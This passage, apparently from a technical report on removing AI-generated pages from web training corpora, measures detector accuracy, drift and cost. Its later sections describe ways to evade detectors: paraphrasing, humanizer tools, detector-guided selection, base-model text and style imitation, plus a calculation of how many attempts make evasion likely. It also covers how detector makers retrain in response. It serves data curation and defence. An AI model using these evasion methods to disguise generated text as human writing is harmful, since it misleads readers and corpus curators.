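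For languages other than English, the open model caught only 36.3% of generated text. If 17% of a set of pages are generated, removing 36.3% of those would leave a corpus that is still 11.5% generated, even if no human-written pages were wrongly removed. The smaller EditLens classifier caught 0.5%, and Binoculars 15.1%. Pangram 4, the company's commercial detector, caught 70.8% of the same texts, so most of them can be detected. However, more than half of the non-English pages in the crawl sample were in languages that none of the test sets covered, and the benchmark lacks French, Spanish, Dutch and Japanese.

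The earlier example of a million pages, a quarter of them generated, assumed a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The next table repeats it with the open model's measured sensitivity of about 72% and false-positive rate of about 4.5%. The last column is for Pangram 4, which wrongly flagged 2 of 20,100 old pages, or 0.01%. Its overlap with the open model on the RAID benchmark implies a sensitivity of about 87%.

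| Per million pages | Original example | Open Pangram | Pangram 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated pages missed | 25,000 | 70,000 | 32,500 |
| Human pages wrongly removed | 7,500 | 33,750 | 75 |
| Precision | 96.8% | 84.2% | 99.97% |
| Generated share of what is kept | 3.3% | 8.9% | 4.2% |

The open model would still remove most of the generated text, but it would leave almost three times as much behind as in the original example. In an average crawl, it would miss about 111 million pages and wrongly remove 54 million. The commercial detector would wrongly remove far fewer pages. It would also miss fewer, though the difference is smaller.

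The sensitivity figures for both come mostly from text generated by 2023 models, so they may be too high or too low for newer pages. He and Govindan ran Pangram's commercial detector on 660 blog posts from the overhauled Wix builder and 660 pages from 2014, and it classified all 1,320 correctly. Pangram gave Visokay and colleagues free credits, though they report that the company did not direct the research or see the results before release.

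A sensible local test is to run a sample of pages crawled before 2022 through the same extraction and filtering steps as the rest of the pool, then find the threshold that meets the policy cap on those pages. The curator should do this separately for bilingual pages, long pages and any other group where errors are common. The generated examples for measuring sensitivity should preferably come from models and website builders that the detector's developers did not use.

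### Why a second detector helps less than expected

If one detector misses 28% of generated text and another misses 27%, and their misses are independent, about 7.6% of the text (0.28 × 0.27) will get past both. The actual share is probably higher, because text that is hard for one detector is often hard for another, particularly when it closely resembles human writing.

In the RAID results from Visokay and colleagues, the open Pangram model missed 28.0% of 2,891 generated texts and Binoculars missed 27.3%. Based on the number that both flagged, both missed about 13%, nearly twice what we would expect if their errors were independent. Differences in text length do not explain the overlap, because the correlation between their errors was about the same within each length group.

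The overlap is larger for two detectors from the same company. Pangram 4 missed 36% of the texts that the open model missed, but only 4% of those the open model caught. Adding the open model to Pangram 4 would therefore reduce the misses from about 13% to 10%. If the two detectors' misses were independent, they would fall to 3.5%.

False positives, by contrast, were nearly independent. Among 1.77 million English and bilingual pages from before 2022, the open Pangram model and Binoculars both flagged 5,278, close to the 5,422 that independence would predict. A curator who removes every page that either detector flags would therefore wrongly remove about 7.4% of English-only pages, nearly the sum of the detectors' separate rates of 4.5% and 3.0%. Adding the second detector brings in almost all of its false positives but only part of the expected gain in sensitivity.

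Requiring both detectors to flag a page before removing it would wrongly remove only 0.3% of the old pages, but sensitivity on RAID would fall to 58%. Sensitivity would probably be much lower on recent pages, because Binoculars now flags so few of the pages that the open model flags.

Tests by He and Govindan suggest that the second detector should measure something different from the first. Fast-DetectGPT, like Binoculars, relies on how predictable the tokens are, and adding it to Binoculars left the miss rate for whole websites at 1.5% while raising false positives from 0.12% to 0.30%. L2D has a language model rewrite the text and uses the result for detection. Adding L2D to Binoculars instead cut misses to 0.68% and false positives to 0.04%, though L2D costs about six times as much to run as Binoculars. Combining all 15 detectors they tested was no better than using Binoculars and L2D.

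### What it costs to score a crawl

Visokay and colleagues report that the open Pangram model processed 30.1 texts a second, nearly three times as many as Binoculars, which processed 10.6. At those speeds, Pangram would take about 20 months to score the 1.59 billion readable pages in an average crawl, and Binoculars would take almost five years. The researchers don't say which GPUs they used or how many, so the speeds can't be converted into a cost.

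He and Govindan ran Binoculars on a rented Nvidia H100, a data-center GPU, using compressed versions of the detector's language models. Scoring 15 pages from each of 100,000 sites cost about $300, or one cent for every 50 pages. At that rate, an average crawl would cost about $320,000. If an H100 rents for $4 an hour, that is 80,000 GPU-hours, or about a month on 100 GPUs. The open Pangram model might cost around $110,000 if its speed advantage is the same on that hardware.

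Commercial detectors are far more expensive at their public prices. In Jabarian and Imas's test, checking an average news article cost 2.3 cents with Pangram, 4.2 cents with OriginalityAI and 5.7 cents with GPTZero. He and Govindan paid Pangram about $100 for 1,320 pages, or 7.6 cents each. At these prices, one crawl would cost $36 million to $120 million. A large developer could presumably negotiate a lower price, but most curators will use a commercial detector only on samples, to check a cheaper one.

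Running the detector later in the pipeline also costs much less. Olmo 3's pipeline began with 252.6 billion documents and had 9.7 billion left after rule-based filtering and deduplication. At the H100 price, running Binoculars would cost about $50 million before those steps and $2 million after them. A curator who runs the detector after them should measure its errors on what remains, because the earlier steps change the mix of pages.

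### Judging whole sites

A curator can also reduce errors by classifying sites instead of pages, as He and Govindan did for the website counts described earlier. Their system, DeGenTWeb, extracts the main text from each page and keeps English pages with at least 200 tokens. It then applies the quality rules from Dolma, a public training corpus, and drops any page that shares more than half its text with other pages on the site. Binoculars scores 15 of the remaining pages. The system takes the nine values that divide these scores into tenths, so it uses their whole range and not only the average. A linear support vector machine, a simple classifier with only ten adjustable numbers here, uses those nine values to classify the site as mostly generated or not.

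To test the system, the researchers used 10,000 sites from a 2014 crawl as examples of human-written sites. They made generated versions of 1,172 of these sites by replacing the main text with text from one of eight language models, keeping the menus and layout unchanged. They ran the test 30 times, dividing the sites into training and test sets differently each time. In 90% of the trials, the system's rates were no higher than the figures below.

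| Test | Human sites wrongly flagged | Generated sites missed |
|---|---|---|
| One page per site | 0.70% | 15.2% |
| 15 pages, any English page | 1.7% | 13.7% |
| 15 pages of at least 200 tokens | 0.82% | 6.0% |
| Same, after Dolma's rules | 0.22% | 1.4% |
| Same, after removing repetitive pages | 0.12% | 1.5% |

Choosing suitable pages mattered as much as having more of them. Fifteen unfiltered pages produced a higher false positive rate than one suitable page. The system missed only 2% to 3% of sites from two commercial website builders that were not in its training data. When the researchers had models rewrite human-written pages without replacing their content, the system flagged at most 0.6% of the sites.

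An earlier version, *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (He, Govindan and Madhyastha, 2025), shows how a small test can mislead. It reported perfect accuracy on 120 test sites, but its detector wrongly flagged 16 (1.2%) of the 1,315 sites that Common Crawl had captured entirely before ChatGPT's release. Only 60 of the test sites were human-written, so a perfect result was quite likely even at that error rate.

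The system's main limitation is coverage. The researchers sampled about 1.3 million sites from recent crawls, and only 117,069, or 9%, had 15 suitable pages. The system cannot classify the rest, which include many of the small business sites where generated text is most common. It also depends on Binoculars, so it fails on text from many of the newest models, as described earlier.

About 80% of the sites it flagged had a clear financial purpose, such as selling a service or showing ads, compared with 60% of the others. One group of 18 sites shared an advertising account and had published more than 290,000 posts. Each site credited its articles to a single invented author. A curator who finds one site like this can use the shared account to find more, without relying on the text.

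Search rankings are unlikely to help filter out generated sites. He and Govindan searched Bing for 10,000 how-to titles, and 44% of the searches returned at least one mostly generated site in the top ten. Generated sites had a median rank of 12, compared with 11 for other sites.

Removing whole sites can also discard old human writing. About two-thirds of the flagged sites from the search results already existed before 2023. On those with enough pages from before and after ChatGPT's release, Binoculars flagged 5% of the earlier pages and 65% of the later ones. A curator could therefore apply a site's label only to its recent pages and keep the older ones, at least where an archive confirms their age, since dates on the pages are less reliable.

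### Errors on second-language writers

In a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays by non-native English speakers. Those detectors relied on predictability. Binoculars divides perplexity by cross-perplexity, which should help somewhat because a simple passage can lower both. A supervised classifier can avoid the problem if its training data includes enough second-language writing. This may be why the admissions-exam detectors that Jiang and colleagues built in 2024 showed no such bias.

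Newer tests of general-purpose detectors provide little direct evidence on this. Jabarian and Imas included six kinds of writing but did not separate native from second-language writers, and neither did Visokay and colleagues. The old crawls provide some indirect evidence about Pangram 4, which scored 15,376 English and bilingual pages from before 2022 and flagged at most two. If second-language writers wrote just 5% of those pages, or about 770, an error rate of 61% would have caused about 470 false flags. A bias as large as the one in 2023 therefore seems very unlikely for that detector on ordinary web pages, though edited company pages may be easier to classify than students' essays.

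The open model's 4.5% error rate on old English-only pages is too high for the same reasoning to rule out a very high error rate in a small group. A curator using the open model should test it on pre-2022 texts by authors known to be writing in a second language. If it flags none of 300 such texts, the curator can be about 95% confident that the error rate for similar writing is below 1%.

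## Keeping classifiers accurate as models and web pages change

The same detector can pass a careful local test and do much worse a year later because the crawl has changed, even if nobody has tried to fool it. The mix of pages may be different, more of them may be machine-generated, or people and models may now write differently.

The mix of pages matters because error rates vary by type of page. Pages in Common Crawl, for example, have been getting longer. Visokay and colleagues report that the share of readable pages with at least 300 words rose from 49.1% in January 2019 to 54.3% in August 2026, while the share with fewer than 150 words fell from 24.3% to 20.6%. If each detector kept the false-positive rates it had at each length on English pages from before 2022, the shift in length alone would raise the open Pangram model's overall rate from about 4.4% to 4.5%, because it makes the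 most mistakes on long pages, and lower Binoculars' rate from 3.2% to 3.0%. Longer pages also tend to raise sensitivity, so a detector may flag more pages even if prevalence hasn't changed. These effects are small, but the effect could be very large if a curator starts collecting bilingual pages, because the open Pangram model makes far more mistakes on those.

A rise in the share of web text that is generated makes the filtered corpus worse, even though it changes neither of the detector's error rates and so isn't drift in the strict sense. At the recent pace, that share would rise from 24% to 40% in two years. The detector in the earlier examples would then leave a corpus that is 6.3% generated, compared with 3.1% today.

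The writing itself can change much more abruptly, as it did with the Wix overhaul that defeated the system built by He and Govindan.

### Old detectors and new models

*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) is the most detailed study of this problem. It used 4,000 scientific abstracts published before ChatGPT and 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, released between June 2023 and August 2026. Each model condensed every abstract to a list of key points and then wrote a new abstract from the list. The researchers trained detectors on different subsets of these rewrites and set the thresholds so that each detector flagged 1% of human abstracts.

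| Rewrites used for training | Share of rewrites caught |
|---|---|
| From the model under test | Median 99.9% |
| From that model and the company's earlier ones | Median 99.3% |
| From the company's earlier models only | 85.5% or more for 18 of 20 models, but 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer |
| From GPT-4 only | At most 0.6% for GPT-5 and every later OpenAI model |
| From Qwen2.5 only | 86% for Qwen3.8, a much later Alibaba model |

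A detector can therefore work well through several model releases and then fail at the next, so its age is a poor guide to whether it still works.

Vocabulary is a better guide. Nakajima and Mizuno counted how often each word appeared in each model's rewrites and compared the models using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P(w) and Q(w) are the frequencies of word *w* for two models, and M(w) is the average of the two, then

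JSD = ½ Σ P(w) log₂[P(w)/M(w)] + ½ Σ Q(w) log₂[Q(w)/M(w)]

The divergence between two models' vocabularies is 0 if they use each word as often as each other and 1 if they have no words in common. The larger the divergence, the worse a detector trained on one model tended to do on the other (a rank correlation of −0.85). Detectors collapsed on GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, the two models whose vocabulary differed most from their closest predecessor's. A curator can calculate the divergence from a sample of a new model's output, without retraining the detector. But two collapses aren't enough to establish a cutoff, so a large divergence is only a reason to test the detector.

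Detectors trained only on the newest models can miss text from older ones. Detectors trained on the three GPT-5.6 models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. This matters more for a web crawl than for a journal, because pages that GPT-4 wrote in 2023 are still online.

One way to cover all 23 models is to run a separate detector for each and flag any text that at least one detector flags. This caught at least 98.6% of each model's rewrites, but it also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on a mixture of all the rewrites flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts, but it missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. The best compromise was to keep the separate detectors and make their thresholds stricter until together they flagged about 1% of human abstracts. This version caught a median of 99.3% of rewrites across the models, though it missed about one in six of Muse-Glimmer's.

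Commercial detectors have the same weakness. Pangram 3.3.2 flagged just one of 5,000 human abstracts in this study, but it missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's, probably because that version of Pangram came out in May 2026 and Muse-Glimmer in August. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) found a similar delay with GPT-5.4. When OpenAI released the model in March 2026, Pangram flagged only 34% of the abstracts it wrote, but detection improved greatly after the May update. Pangram reported catching 99.5% of GPT-5.4's text at the time of the model's release. The paper suggests that the length of the texts or its choice of prompt may explain the difference.

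Scientific abstracts are short and formal, so they may be harder to classify than most web pages, and Pangram did recognize every test post from the new Wix builder. Open detectors have more trouble with such pages. When He and Govindan replaced Binoculars with other open detectors, the best of them, L2D, still missed up to 43% of the new Wix sites. They also made seven sites with each of nine models released in 2026. Their system missed all the sites from five of the models and up to 86% of those from Claude Sonnet 5.5, but no more than 29% of those from MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. With only seven sites per model, a detector that misses all seven could still have a true miss rate as low as 65%.

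Other studies find smaller effects. Kristanto, Hakim and Yusuf (2025), in *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection*, trained a classifier on text from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 that was 90.1% accurate on GPT-3.5, 87.5% on GPT-4 and 86.8% on Claude 3 Opus. In *LLMTrace* (2025), one detector did better on newer models, probably because its training data contained few examples from the small older ones. *WaveDetect* (2026) reports that an older classifier's AUROC varied by 0.04 across versions of GPT-4 but by 0.55 across versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash. Detection depends on how closely a model's text resembles the detector's training data, so new models aren't inherently harder to detect.

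### Changes in the web's style

Web text as a whole is changing too. Bestvater and colleagues counted four features more common in generated text than in human writing. "AI vocabulary" means words such as "delve", "interplay" and "testament". The last row counts sentences that reject one description to introduce another.

| Uses per 10,000 words | January 2023 | July 2023 | July 2024 | January 2026 |
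|---|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 11.2 |
| Oxford commas | 34.0 | 42.6 | 44.1 | 55.5 |
| AI vocabulary | 11.9 | 21.4 | 23.6 | 26.0 |
| "Not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

Most of the increase in AI vocabulary came in the first half of 2023, while em dashes became more common only after mid-2024. A detector that relied on the words typical of 2023 would have had less evidence to use later.

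The early jump in vocabulary is hard to attribute to generated pages alone. The detector flagged less than 3% of .com pages in July 2023. If 3% of all text was generated, that text would have needed to contain more than 300 of these words per 10,000 to produce the increase, which is implausibly many. A change in the mix of pages probably contributed.

The counts also don't show that people have started to write like models. If a tenth of the text in January 2026 was generated and human habits hadn't changed, generated text would have to contain about 60 em dashes per 10,000 words, or about one every 170 words, to explain the rise. That rate is quite believable.

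### Do people now write more like models?

Speech gives better evidence, because nobody can paste a chatbot's answer into an unscripted conversation. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues analyzed 737,083 hours of podcasts. For each word ChatGPT uses unusually often, they estimated how often speakers would have used it without ChatGPT, based on a combination of other words whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release.

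On science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above that estimate 13 to 18 months after the release. It later fell to 15% below it, around the time people began to recognize the word as a sign of AI. But "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed elevated, and 28 of the 36 words that ChatGPT favored most became more common. The team also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used particular synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". When participants later described new pictures without the chatbot, they used the chatbot's synonym 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time.

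So people pick up words from models, but the effect on the language as a whole is less certain. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also finds a moderate shift in unscripted speech, limited to some words, but notes that those words may already have been gaining popularity.

It is unclear whether this has raised false positives. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 detectors on manuscripts that non-native English speakers had sent to an editing service. Between 2018–2022 and 2023–2025, the share of unedited manuscripts flagged by one old classifier, RoBERTa, rose from 92.7% to 96.4%. For another, MAGE, it fell from 21.9% to 10.1%. Some writers may have used AI in the later period, so some of RoBERTa's additional flags could be correct. AI use is a less likely explanation for MAGE's fall, unless MAGE misclassifies text from newer models as human. The kinds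 of manuscripts may also have changed.

Even without AI, human writing can change enough to make a classifier less accurate. Ren and colleagues showed this by pretending that language models had become common after 2010. They trained a classifier on human sentences from 2010 abstracts and AI-generated versions of them, then tested it on abstracts from later years. Its false-positive rate rose from 14.1% in 2010 to 26.6% in 2020. A widely used method based on word frequencies estimated that 15.1% of sentences in the 2020 abstracts were generated, when the true figure was close to zero. The test used single sentences and a small classifier, so a commercial detector scoring whole pages should do better. Still, it is worrying that the classifier mistook unfamiliar human writing for generated text.

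### What old control pages cannot show

Developers usually measure false positives on text from before ChatGPT. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) does this with college applications and finds very low false-positive rates for the "AI" labels of both GPTZero and Pangram. The method works well for writing from that period. But an unchanged detector will always give a page from 2021 the same score, so the measured false-positive rate will stay the same even if people now write differently and the rate on new human pages has doubled.

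Testing on new pages doesn't solve this, because nobody knows which ones people wrote. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that detectors flagged 9% to 15% of original abstracts from 2023 to 2025, but it's unknown how many of those flags were errors. The formula for correcting prevalence estimates requires the current false-positive rate, which is also unknown. When a detector with 90% sensitivity flags 10% of new pages, prevalence is 10.1% if the false-positive rate is still 1%, but 5.9% if it has risen to 5%.

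To separate them, a curator needs recent text that people are known to have written. Ren and colleagues note that this may mean paying writers and making sure they don't use AI, and that paid writing won't be typical of everything people write.

They also tested a partial remedy that needs no new human labels: retraining the classifier on known generated text and an unlabeled mixture from the year under test. Generated texts tend to resemble one another, which helps the classifier separate them from the rest of the mixture. In the 2010 experiment, its false-positive rate barely changed, from 9.8% to 10.2%, but this version was worse at catching generated text. The approach could suit curators, who have plenty of unlabeled pages. On abstracts from 2025, Pangram's estimate of AI use was close to the adapted classifier's, which is some evidence that changes in human writing haven't yet caused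 Pangram many errors.

### Quality classifiers age too

The same reasoning applies to a quality classifier trained on the web before ChatGPT. A good-set classifier's scores reflect the density ratios at the time it was trained. Suppose tidy explanatory articles made up 2% of the good set and 0.5% of the old pool, which gave them a score of 0.8. If generated articles raise the share of such articles in the pool to 2%, the correct score falls to 0.5, but the old classifier will still give them 0.8.

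If the threshold originally kept 10% of the pool, including all of these articles, they made up 5% of the corpus. With the same threshold and the new pool, they would make up about 18% of the corpus. Retraining the classifier on the new pool would correct the score, but it would also lower the scores of good human-written articles in the same style.

Classifiers that copy a large model's ratings have a related problem, because a page's style is now a weaker clue to its content. Before ChatGPT, writing a clear, well-organized page usually took effort, but now a model can produce that style on any subject.

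No published study seems to have tested one quality classifier on several years of crawls, so the size of these effects is unknown. They are easier to check than a detector's false positives, because a person can judge whether a new page is accurate and useful without knowing who wrote it. A curator can label a fresh sample from each crawl and compare those labels with the classifier's scores.

### A monitoring procedure

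For a detector, a workable routine has four parts:

1. Keep a frozen set of human pages from before 2022 and run it through the whole pipeline before each new crawl. Any change in the results must come from the software, such as a vendor's update or a new text extractor.
2. Generate a fresh set of pages with each major model release, and with website builders when they change. Use the same subjects and prompts each time, and keep the older sets.
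3. Report error rates separately by language and site type, then weight them by the current mix of pages. An average can hide a detector that has failed completely in one language.
4. Collect a smaller set of recent human writing whose origin is certain, to look for the errors that the frozen set can't reveal.

Fresh test sets must contain text whose origin is known. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tests five detectors on 1,000 news articles published on November 10 and 11, 2026, after every detector's release. But the labels come from another detector, Pangram 4.1, so the test measures agreement with Pangram rather than accuracy. Detectors could also rely on dates if all the human pages are old and all the generated ones are new. The paper checks for this by changing every year mentioned in a document to 2026, which made no difference to the language models it tested as detectors.

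The sets must also be large enough. Suppose a curator wants to notice if sensitivity falls from 90% on the old set to 85% on a new one. A test at the 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size, needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15] / (0.90 − 0.85)² ≈ 680

documents in each set. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With sets of this size, an observed fall of about 3.5 points is statistically significant. The documents should be independent, so 680 pages from a few sites or prompts would not be enough.

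Detecting larger failures takes far fewer documents. About 60 per set would reveal a fall from 90% to 70%, so a curator can still check for a drop that large in a language with little test data. Detecting a small change in a low false-positive rate takes more, about 2,300 human-written pages per set for a rise from 1% to 2%.

A reasonable rule is to retrain or switch detectors when sensitivity on a major new model's text falls by at least 5 points and the drop is statistically significant. If 25% of documents are generated and the false-positive rate is 1%, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85% across all generated text would raise the generated share of the filtered corpus from 3.3% to 4.8%. If the curator tests 20 combinations of language and site type, about one will show a significant change by chance, so it is worth repeating the test on new documents before retraining or switching.

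After retraining, the curator should use the human pages to reset the threshold and test the detector on every older set, since it may have become worse at catching text from older models. Common Crawl keeps its past releases, so a curator can use the new detector to rescore pages that the old one let through.

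## Evasion, and how detector makers respond

Deliberate evasion, unlike drift, tends to run in a cycle. A company releases a detector, other people alter text or tune models until the output passes, and the company retrains the detector on the kind of text that got through. Thorat and Caines (2025), in *DACTYL*, compare this cycle to the contest over social media bots, which dates back to 2010. They argue that a detector can still be useful, but only if its maker keeps looking for weaknesses and retraining it.

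### Ways past a detector

Rewording is the oldest method of evasion. In 2023 Sadasivan and colleagues had a second model paraphrase generated passages of about 300 tokens up to five times. At a false-positive rate of 1%, OpenAI's old RoBERTa classifier caught 100% of the originals but only 60% of the paraphrases. The AUROC of a zero-shot detector fell from 0.965 to 0.252, so it usually rated the paraphrases as more human than the human-written articles. Human raters scored 89% of the paraphrases highly for grammar and text quality.

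Zero-shot detectors are also vulnerable to changes in individual words. *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) tested six of them on text altered this way. On the benchmark's own score, Binoculars lost 27% to 41%, Fast-DetectGPT lost 62% to 66%, and the other four lost more than 90%.

Rewording can also make generated text easier to detect. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a small language model lightly rewrote 400 ChatGPT answers, and every detector then separated them from human text at least as well as before, because the rewriting model had added patterns of its own. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) found that paraphrasing made text look more machine-like. But people can also make generated text harder to detect without meaning to. *ARB* (2026) describes an experiment in which translating, summarizing or paraphrasing ChatGPT's answers lowered the accuracy of trained classifiers by 12 to 13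 points.

Commercial humanizers vary widely in how well they evade detectors. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) examined how 11 of them rewrote the same 33 texts. Seven commercial detectors had estimated the probability that a person wrote each rewrite, and these estimates averaged 0.13 for the weakest tool and 0.96 for the strongest.

Other methods use a detector's score as a guide. An evader can generate several versions of a text and keep the ones that score as most human. In *HLPD* (2025), four rounds of selection with one detector lowered the AI probability given by a different detector, GPTZero, by 74%. *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025) uses a detector to guide the rewording, and reports much lower detection rates with little or no loss of quality in most cases. An evader can also train a model to write text that scores as human. *StealthRL* (2026) did this with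 a model of only 4 billion parameters and no access to the detectors' inner workings.

Some generated text passes detectors without rewriting. A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but not trained further to be a chatbot. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* that GPTZero and Pangram often classified text from base models as human, although they flagged text from the chat versions of the same models. *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* (2026) repeated the test on Pangram 4. The detector flagged 14 of 30 texts from an 8-billion-parameter base model, but only 3 of 30 from one model about four times that size and 1 of 30 from another.

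### Epoch AI's test of style imitation

Asking a model to copy a particular writer takes no special tools, and someone might do it only to get a consistent voice. The research organization Epoch AI measured how often such text gets past the detectors available in June 2026.

The test used 495 human-written passages of about 500 words each, all from before ChatGPT, by 99 writers of blogs, fiction and scientific papers. For each writer, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each read five of the real passages and wrote a new piece in the same style, on a subject the model chose. Each model then wrote a second piece on the same subject from a plain prompt, such as a request for a short story about a lost dog. This produced 297 imitations and 297 plainly prompted passages. The researchers removed titles and headings so that the detectors had to rely on the prose.

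| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged | 0% (0 of 495) | 0% (0 of 495) | 4% (19 of 495) |
| Plain prompts missed | 0% (0 of 297) | 1% (2 of 297) | 0% (1 of 297) |
| Imitations missed | 10% (30 of 297) | 11% (32 of 297) | 18% (53 of 297) |
| Imitated fiction missed | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Imitated blogs missed | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Imitated scientific text missed | 25% | 24% | 29% |

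Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false positives were fiction, a tenth of all the human fiction in the test. Scientific text was the hardest genre for all three detectors, perhaps because its conventions leave less room for a model's usual style to show. Pangram missed 20% of Gemini's imitations but 5% each of Claude's and GPT-5.5's. It missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific passages.

Pangram and GPTZero can also label a document "Mixed", meaning part human and part AI. Epoch AI counted this label as a miss, because a model had written every AI passage in full. Counting it as a catch would lower Pangram's miss rate on imitations from 10.1% to 6.1%, and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%. Neither detector labeled any human passage "Mixed", so in this test, removing mixed documents would have caught more generated text without losing any human writing.

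The figures for one genre and one model come from only 33 passages, and the test covers only one form of evasion, with each detector at its default setting. The authors were also well known, and the models had probably been trained on their work. This may have made these authors easier to imitate than the staff who write an ordinary company website.

### How makers retrain

Pangram Labs has published the most detailed figures on retraining. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes hard-negative mining, which reduces false positives. The company trained a first classifier, ran it on millions of human documents and collected those it wrongly flagged. For each one, a language model wrote a text on the same subject and of similar length. The company added the human documents and their generated counterparts to the training data, retrained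 the classifier, and repeated the process until it stopped improving.

The false-positive rate fell from 2.29% to 0.02% on human documents held out from training, and from 5.34% to 0.05% on Wikipedia articles. If those rates held for web pages, an average crawl with today's share of generated text would lose about 240,000 human pages instead of 28 million. But the held-out documents came from the same sources as the training data. For email, which the company had left out of training, the report gives a rate of 0.00% in one place and 0.8% in another, so the gain on unfamiliar text is less certain.

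A maker whose detector has few false positives can let it flag more text, but still needs examples of altered text to train it on. In *DAMAGE*, Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025) studied 19 humanizers and paraphrasers and added output from the better ones to Pangram's training data. They ran both human-written and generated documents through the tools and kept the original labels, so that the classifier would learn to ignore the rewriting. The table shows results on student essays at each detector's default threshold.

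| Detector | Generated text caught | Humanized text caught | Human essays wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 95.6% | 34.5% | 1.5% |
| Binoculars | 94.4% | 29.7% | 5.4% |
| Pangram, before retraining | 100% | 73.1% | 0.27% |
| Pangram, after retraining | 100% | 97.5% | 3.4% |

At the default threshold, the retrained classifier caught far more humanized text, but it also flagged more than 12 times as many human essays. Much of the improvement came from flagging more text of every kind. With both versions set to flag 5% of human essays, the old one caught 95.7% of humanized text and the new one 98.3%, so retraining still cut the misses by more than half.

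Whether a curator should accept that trade depends on how common humanized pages are. At the rates in the table, if a quarter of a million pages were generated and the rest human, the retrained version would wrongly remove about 23,500 more human pages. It would also catch about 61,000 more generated pages if every generated page were humanized, and proportionately fewer if only some were. If fewer than 38% were humanized, the extra human pages removed would outnumber the extra generated pages caught. A curator could lose fewer human pages by raising the threshold, but the paper doesn't report how much humanized text the retrained version would then catch.

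The researchers also trained a humanizer to beat their retrained detector, using examples that had got past it. The detector still caught 93.2% of the output. This is encouraging, but the company that makes the detector made only one attempt, and a determined opponent could continue for many rounds. In *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026), training on text that had been paraphrased once also made a detector robust to stronger paraphrasing. Adding text that had been paraphrased twice helped only slightly.

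Results on a detector's own test set can badly overstate what retraining achieves. Thorat and Caines built a collection of imitations and used two methods to train classifiers on it. The standard method did slightly better on the collection's own student essays. On essays from other sources, its lowest false-positive rate was 91%, compared with 0.66% for the alternative, and the two caught similar shares of generated text.

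Other defenses have done less well. *Attacking Only Half the Data* paraphrased every document before scoring it, so that an evader could not control the exact text the detector received. This lowered the AUROC from 0.95 to 0.81 on ordinary text and from 0.96 to 0.77 on text that an attacker had already paraphrased, because the paraphraser overwrote the evidence in both human and generated documents. Wang and colleagues used Jev, a general-purpose decision model, to judge who had written a set of US government texts and humanized versions of them. With thresholds set to flag 5% of the human texts, Jev caught 57% of the humanized versions, while four dedicated detectors caught 5% to 20%. At its natural threshold of 0.5, however, Jev labeled 24% of the human originals as AI-written, far too many for a web filter.

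### Several rounds in order

In May 2026, Pangram acknowledged that some text from the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models was passing as human, and released version 3.3 to correct this. Pangram says that version also detects humanized text better. Pangram 4 followed in July, and The Decoder reports that it catches 98.83% of text from 13 common humanizers.

| Date | Source | Side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
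| 2023 | Sadasivan and colleagues | Evasion | Repeated paraphrasing cuts one classifier's sensitivity from 100% to 60% |
| July 2024 | Emi and Spero | Detection | Hard-negative mining cuts false positives from 2.29% to 0.02% |
| January 2025 | Masrour and colleagues | Detection | Retraining raises sensitivity to humanized essays from 73.1% to 97.5% |
| June 2025 | *Adversarial Paraphrasing* | Evasion | Detector-guided rewording works against detectors in general |
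| November 2025 | *HLPD* | Evasion | Four rounds of selection cut GPTZero's AI score by 74% |
| May 2026 | Xu and colleagues | Evasion | Base-model text passes GPTZero and Pangram |
| May 2026 | Pangram | Detection | Version 3.3 corrects misses on the newest models |
| June 2026 | Epoch AI | Evasion | Three detectors miss 10% to 18% of imitations |
| July 2026 | The Decoder | Detection | Pangram 4 catches 98.83% of humanized text |
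| September 2026 | *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* | Evasion | Pangram 4 flags 3 and 1 of 30 texts from the two largest base models tested |

These tests used different texts and thresholds, so their figures can't be compared directly. Detector makers have mostly succeeded against methods they had examples of. Masrour and colleagues, for instance, deliberately left text from base models out of their training data because it was worse and few people used those models. That was sensible at the time, but Pangram still has trouble with such text almost two years later.

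### What each side pays

An evader needs only one version of a page to pass. If each version passes with probability *m*, and the versions are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* versions passes is

1 − (1 − m)^k

At the 10% miss rate that Epoch AI found for Pangram on imitations, 22 versions of a page would give a 90% chance that at least one passes the detector. At the 25% miss rate for scientific text, eight versions would give the same chance. Both figures assume that each version has an independent chance of passing, but real versions of the same page resemble one another, so some pages would need many more attempts and others might never pass.

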